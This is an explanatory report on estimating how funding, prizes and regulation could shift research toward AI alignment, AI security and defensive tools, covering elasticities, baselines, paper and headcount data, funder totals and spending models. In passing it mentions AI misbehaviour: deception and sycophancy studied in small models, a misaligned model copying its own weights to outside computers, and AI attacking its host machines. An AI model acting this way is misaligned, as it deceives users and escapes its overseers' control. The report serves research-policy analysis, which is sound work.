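# How far funding, prizes and regulation could shift research toward AI alignment and defensive tools: estimates and their uncertainty

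## What does it mean to estimate how far research can be redirected?

Governments, companies and charities can influence what scientists and engineers work on by paying for research through grants, lowering its cost through tax relief, offering a prize, promising to buy the result, or making a rule that firms can meet only by doing the research. Economists have measured what followed when governments used these instruments in energy, medicine and defense. The same instruments could support research that makes artificial intelligence safer. Estimating redirection means estimating how much more of this protective research takes place when a funder or regulator adopts a policy of a given size than would have taken place anyway.

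Most of the difficulty lies in separating the research a policy adds from baseline growth, which is the growth a field would have had without the policy. Additional research is the research that nobody would have done without it. Only the total can be observed, so any estimate of additional research also requires an estimate of the baseline, even if that estimate is unstated.

### Alignment research, AI security and defensive tools

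Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), oversight, and evaluation for misaligned behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score on three to five safety tests, and then tried again. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a further test that the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers had offered ideas for seven of the failures, and on those seven the agents'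 best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

AI security protects AI systems themselves against theft, sabotage and manipulation. The most valuable thing to steal is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of about 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. One requirement is a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. Weights fill very large files, so even an intruder who had defeated every other safeguard could not copy them out in a useful time. However, the limit may rule out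 training a model across several distant sites, which the standard lists as an open problem.

Defensive tools are technology that protects against misuse or failure of AI and other systems, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a recent example. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of the possible inputs. It used to take experts years. Working with the company Theorem, the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and this uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing project for open-source code, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith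 (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

These three fields overlap, so adding up separate counts of them would count some work twice. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the security field should do next. Its list includes tamper-proof hardware for model weights, which is clearly AI security. But it also includes AI that writes more secure code, which is a defensive tool, and the study of AI systems that attack the computers they run on, which could also count as alignment research. Thiergart's group likewise expects defenses against foreign spies to overlap heavily with defenses against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself to outside computers.

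Vague boundaries between kinds of research also let people relabel existing work as the favored kind to qualify for money or comply with a rule. Some people stand to gain financially from where those boundaries are drawn. Four of the twelve people who wrote the priorities paper disclose ties to firms that sell AI security or monitoring products, and acknowledge that the recommendations could enlarge those firms' markets. Independent reviewers had that disclosure when they checked the paper.

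### The idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the proposal to advance protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that someone would almost certainly evade a ban on a commercially valuable technology, but that societies have some power over the speed and order of invention. He said they should use it to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, such as by developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics before biological weapons. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators, using low-emission energy as the precedent. They proposed delaying technologies that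 raise risk and favoring defensive technologies, safety technologies, and safer substitutes. This requires people to foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they judged that people can sometimes do both.

Estimates of redirection concern the ability to change timing, but they still depend on foresight, because somebody has to decide which research counts as protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, collected cases in which informed people disagree about this. A missile shield looks defensive, yet a country that feels safe behind one may be readier to strike first. Bostrom's essay listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology; Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*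 (2026) points out a similar problem with software that finds security flaws, since attackers can use the flaws that defenders want to repair. Capability research avoids this problem because it is defined as work that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. A single project can therefore be both capability research and protective research, and anyone counting carefully has to state how they handled such projects.

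### Elasticities, and why they do not average

Economists usually express the effect of a policy on research as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. For example, if a government raises grants to a field by 10 percent and the field then produces 4 percent more papers than it otherwise would have, the elasticity of papers with respect to grants is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4. For large changes, the percentages compound. If the elasticity stays constant at ε, multiplying grants by *k* multiplies papers by *k* to the power ε, so doubling grants multiplies papers by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, a rise of 32 percent rather than 40.

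Four elasticities matter for research policy.

| Elasticity | What changes by one percent | What responds | Instruments it helps to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | What research costs a firm after tax relief | The firm's research spending | Tax credits, subsidies |
| Market size | Expected sales | New products or trials | Purchase promises, rules that create demand |
| Public money | Government research spending | Private or total research spending, or papers and patents | Grants |
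| Supply of researchers | Researchers' pay | The number of qualified researchers | Any policy that has to hire people |

The middle of the range of published values for all four is not a meaningful estimate of how research responds to policy. The price elasticity is normally negative, since firms do less research when it costs more, while the other three are normally positive. The values also measure dollars spent, products launched or people employed, which have no common unit in which to average them.

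The public-money elasticity also depends on the government's initial share of the field. Suppose public funders provide $10 million of a $100 million field, then double their spending while private spending stays the same. Each added public dollar adds a dollar to total research spending, but the total rises by only 10 percent after a 100 percent rise in public money, an elasticity of 0.1. In a field where government pays half, the same dollar-for-dollar result gives an elasticity of 0.5. Public money may also raise private spending on the same research, which is called crowding in, or displace it, which is called crowding out. A reader can't tell from an elasticity of 0.1 alone whether either has happened.

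What one can do with different elasticities is combine them in sequence, each at its own step. Consider a budget for researchers' salaries that grows by 10 percent. Some of the increase hires more people and some of it merely raises pay, and the supply elasticity settles the division. If the elasticity is 2, so that one percent more pay brings in two percent more researchers, pay rises by about 3.2 percent and the number of researchers by about 6.6 percent. If it is 0.5, the figures trade places: 6.6 percent more pay and 3.2 percent more researchers. The grant program is identical in both cases, and in the second it buys about half as much extra work. (For small changes, the part of the budget increase that turns into people is η/(1+η), where η is the supply elasticity.)

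### Level, growth and share

"More alignment research" can mean a higher level (the amount done in a year), a higher growth rate (how fast that amount is rising), or a higher share (its size relative to capability research). A policy can change one of these a lot and barely affect another.

Level and growth are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a policy causes a one-time rise of 50 percent in the level of a field, spread over three years. Growth rates can be added across years if they are measured in log points, which are 100 times the change in the natural logarithm. For small changes, a log point is close to one percent. A 50 percent rise is 100 × ln(1.5), or 40.5 log points. Over three years, that is 13.5 log points of extra growth a year, or about 14.5 percent a year compounded, with no extra growth in the fourth year.

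In this example, the field starts at 100 units of research and has baseline growth of 20 log points (about 22 percent) a year. Without the policy, it reaches 182 units after three years and 332 after six. With the policy, it reaches 273 and then 498. The policy makes the field 50 percent larger at both dates but doesn't change its growth rate between them. An analyst who saw only the first three years, and assumed that the extra 13.5 log points of growth a year would last, would predict that after ten years the field would be nearly 3.9 times as large as it would have been without the policy. It would actually be 1.5 times as large.

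Alignment's share of research differs from the other measures because it also depends on capability research. In the next illustration, alignment research grows by 30 percent a year and capability research by 60 percent. The last column adds a policy that raises the level of alignment research by half within the three years.

| | Start | After three years, no policy | After three years, with policy |
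|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 100 | 220 | 330 |
| Capability research | 900 | 3,686 | 3,686 |
| Alignment share of the two | 10% | 5.6% | 8.2% |

Alignment research more than doubles without help and more than triples with it, but its share falls either way. Redirection is a rise in one kind of research relative to another, not growth in both. By that definition, the policy has redirected no research compared with the starting date, but a good deal compared with what would have happened without it. A policy estimate needs the second comparison. A critic who points to the falling share and a funder who points to the tripled field can both be factually correct.

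Which of the three matters most depends on why one wants the research. If safety requires a fixed body of work, such as proofs for a known list of software libraries, the level determines how soon it is finished. If every advance in capability brings new failures to study, protective work has to keep pace, and the share is the better guide. Bostrom's argument is about the order of arrival, so it also concerns relative speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI will itself widen the gap by speeding up safety research less than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. The experiment by Chen and colleagues does not settle whether this will happen, since they chose failures for which public tests already existed, but it suggests that any lag will be uneven within alignment research.

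### From a policy to additional research

A policy moves money, the money pays for researchers and computing power, and these produce additional research. Policies differ in how they move the money. A grant provides it immediately. An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever reaches a stated technical result. It pays only afterwards, so competitors must first find money for the work. An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a specification. It works by raising expected sales. Regulation may involve no public money and instead require firms to spend their own.

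Some of a policy's effect can be lost at each step. Public money may crowd out private money, part of a budget may go to higher pay instead of more research, and researchers may meet a quota by relabeling existing work. These losses compound, so if three steps each pass on 80 percent of the effect, only about 51 percent remains. An error in estimating any one step also carries through to the final estimate.

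Time matters as well as quantity. Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to measures with long lead times, such as secure buildings and security features inside AI chips, because chip designers need years to add such features. Funding for that kind of work can arrive promptly and still produce little within three years.

The middle of the chain is where AI may differ most from the fields economists have studied. In the alignment experiment, the human researchers received $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, excluding the graphics processor. Where agents can do the work, the supply of computing power may limit what a larger budget achieves more than a shortage of trained people does. People still had to choose the failures and build or select the tests, so a shortage of people would still impose some limit. But an elasticity from a field where nearly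 all research needed a scientist's time could be too high or too low for AI. Transfer error is the gap between an estimate carried over from another setting and the true value in the new one.

Whether additional research would lower risk is a separate question. Good research can go unused, and Gekker and colleagues observe that cost and the difficulty of distributing and integrating security fixes can delay or prevent their adoption. The resulting defenses may also be inadequate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive technology, arguing that once many actors hold advanced AI, defenses would have to work in every relevant domain, including against every weapon of mass destruction. Even a policy that doubled research on defensive tools might not answer this objection.

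## How large is this research now, and how fast is it growing?

AI safety research is a small but fast-growing part of AI research, and its growth rate depends on what is counted. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the main conferences and the largest funder's commitments both roughly doubled, while the field's technical staff has grown 21 percent a year over the long run, according to a headcount. Most of these counts cover "AI safety", which includes alignment research, some AI security and work against deliberate misuse, so their totals are larger than those for alignment research alone.

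### Papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at three annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2026, a group of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model had four classes to choose from: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class.

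| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 count of safety papers already exceeds the total for 2025, although it doesn't include NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year. Safety papers make up a similar share of the papers at each conference, so their share is more reliable than their count for comparing years.

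Safety papers doubled from 2024 to 2025, a rise of 70 log points, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted 38 percent more papers of all kinds, which accounts for 32 of those log points. The rising share of safety papers accounts for the other 38. This rise in share is redirection in the strict sense, but only within published research, because companies leave much of their capability research unpublished.

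The safety class is also broader than alignment research. Fifty-five percent of it is on interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457) and scalable oversight (164), which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Another third covers adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. Much of that work protects models against hostile users, so it is closer to AI security. The dataset has very few papers on some topics that safety researchers discuss a great deal. For example, the model classified only nine as work on control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned. The dataset leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers often publish.

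Because the model read only titles and abstracts, the count depends on how authors describe their work, and relabeling can raise it. The group published its criteria and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check individual decisions. Readers can't tell from this material how much of the rise since 2023 comes from a change in vocabulary.

### Who stands behind the papers

The same group then searched the affiliations and acknowledgments in the safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers contained at least one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the group could retrieve did, or 16 percent. The number of papers with such a name grew 30-fold, while the number without one rose from 4 to 804. The group estimates that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and correcting for that would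 raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent.

The list includes AI companies, so the share of papers with philanthropic funding is probably even smaller. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers across all eight years under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

Money earmarked for safety therefore did not directly pay for most of the growth in papers. Dividing that growth by the growth in philanthropic spending would not give a valid elasticity, because most of those papers came from researchers with no visible connection to the spending.

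The finding is much weaker evidence that the money had little effect. Funded groups may have opened up topics that others then pursued, released tools that others used, or trained students who now work in ordinary university departments. A paper supported by a general science agency would probably count as unlinked even if the agency had set the grant aside for safety. Nor can we assume that the 804 unlinked papers would have appeared without earmarked money. Measuring the effect would require comparing topics or researchers that received money with similar ones that did not.

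Submissions to ICLR and ICML 2026 closed by the end of January 2026, so the latest count also provides almost no evidence about the effect of the much larger sums that funders committed later that year.

### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts staff in full-time equivalents, where two people working half-time count as one. It lists 67 active organizations with 604 full-time equivalents in technical work, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The author guessed each organization's count after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

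The growth rate of 21 percent a year comes from a curve fitted to the technical total from 2010 to 2025, and it is probably too low. The author assumed that every organization has had its present number of staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, enters the data with 30 safety staff in 2010. This assumption inflates the early totals and leaves out growth from hiring at existing organizations. The author's earlier model, which assumed that each organization started with one person and grew steadily, gave 28 percent a year. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the author also suspected that the number of safety researchers had grown faster in universities than at dedicated organizations, which fits the pattern in the conference papers.

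Readers of the headcount objected that it misses many people, especially inside companies. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, for a total of 85. Its author had counted only teams that work on safety full time, and agreed that this could leave out many employees who do so occasionally. Olson (2026) made a separate rough estimate in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, more than ten times the number in the headcount. Olson's definition of a safety role is unclear and may include policy staff or content moderators. For illustration, replacing 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to 892.

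The headcount also undercounts university researchers. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a member of the center put the number at about 18 and added that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader noticed that each revision of the headcount had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number was probably 50 to 100 percent higher than the current one. That would put the technical field in 2025 at roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

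Nobody appears to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. The 2025 figure may already be badly out of date. Short research fellowships alone were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 headcount, though many of those fellows will not find jobs in the field.

### Money from outside the companies

Philanthropic funding grew faster than papers or staff. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (including recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 it committed as much as in all of 2025.

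Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on rigorous alignment research and uses AI to automate part of it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The money came six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July that Resolution had existed only since June 2026. No 2025 headcount could therefore have included Resolution, but the grant promised it almost half as much as Coefficient Giving had committed to the whole field that year.

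Some of these commitments, however, cover several years of research. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants add more than $138 million to a single year's commitments but only about $58 million to annual budgets. Comparing 2026 commitments with 2026 papers or staff therefore overstates how much money the field had to spend that year.

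*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for other funders, many of them guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | The funder's own projection is similar |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First-half total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from grants so far and overall plans |
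| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |

Including the smaller funders, the bulletin's figures total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, account for about nine-tenths of the increase. These totals are rough. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is about $50 million above the funder's own, probably because the bulletin adds up grants from two funds with a wider scope. The totals also count some money twice, because one funder gives it to another that passes it on. The OpenAI Foundation's program on AI resilience also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of its $250 million would pay for safety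 research.

The known government programs are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a grant program with several partners. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the program's total funding at £27 million. That total probably includes the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. AISI also does its own research, and its 50 technical staff make it the largest single entry in the 2025 headcount. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder with a program on provably safe AI, appears there with one person, but the headcount is by employer and so is a poor guide to the research ARIA funds elsewhere.

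Much more money may follow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which Coefficient Giving's staff wrote to recruit colleagues, mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to give or invest tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years, though these are not commitments. Resolution also expects new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic's shares begin trading.

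### What companies disclose

AI companies may well spend more on safety research than all of these funders combined, but no leading developer appears to publish an annual budget for it. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. Outsiders can't tell from either description whether spending has risen or fallen.

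Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a short sample, since a single large training run could change the share a good deal. Safety's share of research staff could also be quite different, because reading a model's answers, designing tests and writing proofs can take many hours of skilled work and little computing.

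Even a small share of a large AI company's spending would matter for safety research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If 0.1 percent of that went to safety research, it would come to $800 million over the life of the contracts, close to what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because most of the computing power may go to serving customers and the 6 percent applies only to research and development.

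Company publications do not give a full count of safety research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They warned that companies have reasons to leave such research unpublished. Publishing may help competitors build better products or show attackers how a defense works, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper.

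### Defensive tools

The counts above are a worse guide to defensive tools than to alignment research. Security researchers have their own conferences, which the paper dataset doesn't cover, and software companies develop many security tools as ordinary products. The 2025 headcount's AI security category includes only five organizations, with 21 full-time equivalents in total. The proofs that Anthropic and Theorem produced for open-source libraries may not have appeared in any list of grants or conference papers.

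Funders also tend to combine defensive tools with other work. Coefficient Giving includes security in its AI safety total without a separate figure, and the OpenAI Foundation places cybersecurity under AI resilience. Biosecurity spending is easier to track. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of its announcement. These grants support more than technology, so their total is an upper limit on what Coefficient Giving spent on defensive tools against biological threats.

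### Why the baseline can count money twice

Funding has been rising for years, so its effect is already part of the field's recent growth. An analyst who forecasts baseline growth by extending that trend, and then adds the effect of more funding, may count the same money twice.

In an example with invented numbers, funding doubles every year, research grows by 40 log points (49 percent) a year, and the elasticity of research with respect to funding is 0.3. A doubling is 69 log points, so rising funding accounts for 0.3 × 69, or about 21, of the 40 log points. Other causes, such as growing interest among students, account for the remaining 19.

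| Funding next year | From other causes | From funding | Total growth in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 19 | 0 | 19 log points (21%) |
| Doubles, as before | 19 | 21 | 40 log points (49%) |
| Quadruples | 19 | 42 | 61 log points (84%) |

If the analyst now forecasts the effect of another doubling in funding by adding 21 log points to a baseline of 40, the result is 61, which would be correct only if funding quadrupled. Repeating this error for three years makes the forecast almost 1.9 times too large. The analyst can avoid it either by starting from growth at constant funding (19) and adding the effect of all new money, or by starting from the trend (40) and adding only the effect of money beyond what the trend already includes.

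The risk is probably greater if the baseline counts staff rather than papers. Many of the nonprofits in the headcount depend on the funders listed above, so growth in their staff largely follows growth in grants. Most conference papers have no visible link to those funders. Even for papers, the correct adjustment is unknown, because no one has measured how much of their growth came indirectly from earlier grants.

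As the baseline rises, the same amount of new money also becomes a smaller percentage increase. By the bulletin's totals, a new $100 million government grant program would have raised outside funding by about 18 percent in 2025 but by less than 6 percent in 2026. Multiplying an elasticity by the 2025 percentage will therefore overstate the effect of a program that begins in 2026, even if the elasticity is correct.

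The baseline also differs between topics. Delaney and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research companies have reason to pursue without outside help, because the work improves their reputation, helps them comply with rules or makes their products more useful. Work on better ways of training models on human feedback made up 39 percent of the companies' papers. It also makes models more helpful to customers, so a grant for it could easily pay for something a company would have done anyway. Delaney and colleagues expected slower progress without outside support on safety among many interacting AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. Because less of this research would happen anyway, the same grant would be more likely to add something new.

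## Has anyone estimated this for AI directly?

No one appears to have published an estimate of how far funding, prizes or regulation could shift research toward AI safety, even by applying an elasticity measured in energy, medicine or defense. The closest studies address other questions, such as how much a country should spend to avoid an AI catastrophe, or how an AI developer should divide its computing power. Answering those questions requires an estimate of how effective safety work is, and so far those estimates are assumptions or expert judgments.

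### Research per dollar and risk reduction per dollar

Research per dollar is the amount of additional research that another dollar produces. Risk reduction per dollar is how much less likely a catastrophe becomes when someone spends that dollar. Where the money pays for research, risk reduction per dollar depends on research per dollar and also on how much the research lowers the risk. For small changes, the two elasticities multiply:

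(response of risk to spending) = (response of research to spending) × (response of risk to research)

Even with a perfect estimate of risk reduction per dollar, a funder could not work out how much research the money would add. Suppose that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent. The spending might produce 0.5 percent more research, with each 1 percent more research lowering the risk by 0.02 percent. The two figures could also be 0.05 and 0.2 percent, in which case doubling the budget would increase research by less than 4 percent instead of 41 percent.

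### How much should a country spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, goes straight from money to risk. A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and consumes the rest, *c*. Extinction happens with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If it does not happen, the person goes on to enjoy a future worth *V*, which a factor β discounts to the present. The person therefore chooses *x* to maximize

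u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

where u(*c*) is the benefit of consumption. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in better odds of survival:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

Let η be the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, with its sign reversed to make it positive. By definition, −δ′(*x*) equals ηδ/*x*. Substituting this, and writing *s* for the share of income spent on reducing the risk, gives

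*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/(u′(*c*)*c*)

The ratio of income spent on safety to income consumed equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life in years of consumption.

Jones first fills in the formula with deliberately low values. He assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. He sets the risk at 1 percent over two decades, well below the median of 5 or 10 percent in a survey of AI researchers. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending should be about 1.8 percent of GDP. The value of life and the level of risk have outside sources, even if people dispute them. Jones says only that the effectiveness figure seems plausible.

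In the full model, effectiveness changes with the amount spent. Spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With these baseline values, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This optimum is much higher than 1.8 percent because η, the effectiveness of spending, is 0.275 at that level, more than 27 times the value in the hand calculation, even though the remaining risk and the value of life relative to consumption are both lower.

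Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. One of the random values was the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP on safety would eliminate. Jones drew it from a uniform distribution between 0 and 0.99, which treats almost complete failure and almost complete success as equally likely and isn't based on data about safety spending.

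This assumption can determine how much it is best to spend. By Jones's approximate rule, with the other inputs at their baseline values, the best amount is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about one-sixth of the removable risk. If it would remove half, the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP. If it would remove 80 percent, the best amount falls to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

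The spending in Jones's model is also far larger than that of any current program. A year of US GDP is about $29 trillion, while outside funders expected to give roughly $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026. Under Jones's baseline, spending another $1.8 billion a year for ten years would remove only about 0.04 percent of the removable risk, because the formula makes early dollars only slightly more productive than later ones. If a few billion dollars could pay for some unusually good projects, the true effect would be much larger. The spending in the model also need not go to research. Jones compares it with the US response to Covid-19, when the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity.

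### The asteroid comparison

In the published comment *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more but doubts that it will follow the model's recommendations. Official values of life come from settings such as car and airplane safety, where a country's spending mostly protects its own citizens. Preventing extinction also protects everyone else, so other countries can let whoever acts first pay for it.

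Chevalier looks instead at what governments have paid to prevent asteroid impacts. The annual risk of an impact that would destroy all or a large part of the United States is about 2.4 in a million. If planetary defense has permanently halved that risk, it has reduced the total risk over ten years by 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that would avoid about 4,100 expected deaths, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. The implied value of an American life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

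Public opposition does not seem to explain the gap, since only 9 percent of adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. Chevalier suggests that people may have trouble judging very small probabilities, and expects this problem to be worse for AI, where experts disagree about the probability. The comparison is therefore evidence about how large a safety budget governments might adopt, but not about what that budget would achieve.

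AI safety has no equivalent of NASA's 2022 test, which succeeded in changing the path of a harmless asteroid. Even with that result, Chevalier had to use a "back-of-the envelope guess" that the program had halved the asteroid risk.

### Dividing computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI developer divides computing power, instead of money, among customers, capability research and safety research. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts. At full speed, customers get 45 percent of the computing power, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent.

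The elasticity of capability progress with respect to the computing power used for it is one-half. Four times as much computing power therefore makes progress twice as fast, and half as much makes it about 29 percent slower. Safety research follows a different rule. Half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the developer learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. At a safety share *s*, the speed of learning relative to full speed is

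½ + ½ × √(*s*/5%)

Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. For small changes, the elasticity is 0.25. This elasticity describes how research responds to resources, which a funder needs to know, but Gan assumed both halves of the formula.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
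| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same example; Gan also tries 25% |
| Probability if regulators cap each company's risk | 40% | The same example; Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause |
| Elasticity of capability progress | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Safety's share of computing power | 5% | Assumption |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated computing power | Half | Assumption |
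| Growth of total computing power | Doubles every six months | Illustration, close to Anthropic's recent growth in spending |
| Later danger removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the 40% judgment |

Anthropic's reported 6 percent is a share of research computing power only, so it isn't directly comparable to the 5 percent share. Measured the same way, Gan's developer devotes about 9 percent to safety (5 out of 55).

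Gan then considers a case in which customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period. This lets safety research use a constant 14.8 percent of computing power, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using more of that computing power early lowers the probability to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. If the initial probability is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

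These are large effects for a modest increase in research. In the constant version, safety research gets almost three times its usual computing power but progresses only 36 percent faster. The risk falls so much because each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast that a 12-month pause would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. In the units Gan uses to add up danger, this is a fall from 1.39 to 0.51, so a year of safety research has to cut later danger to about 36 percent of its former level, or by 8.3 percent a month. The fall from 75 to 51 percent is therefore largely the AI Futures Project's judgment about one policy converted into a prediction about another, and it isn't independent evidence that safety research works.

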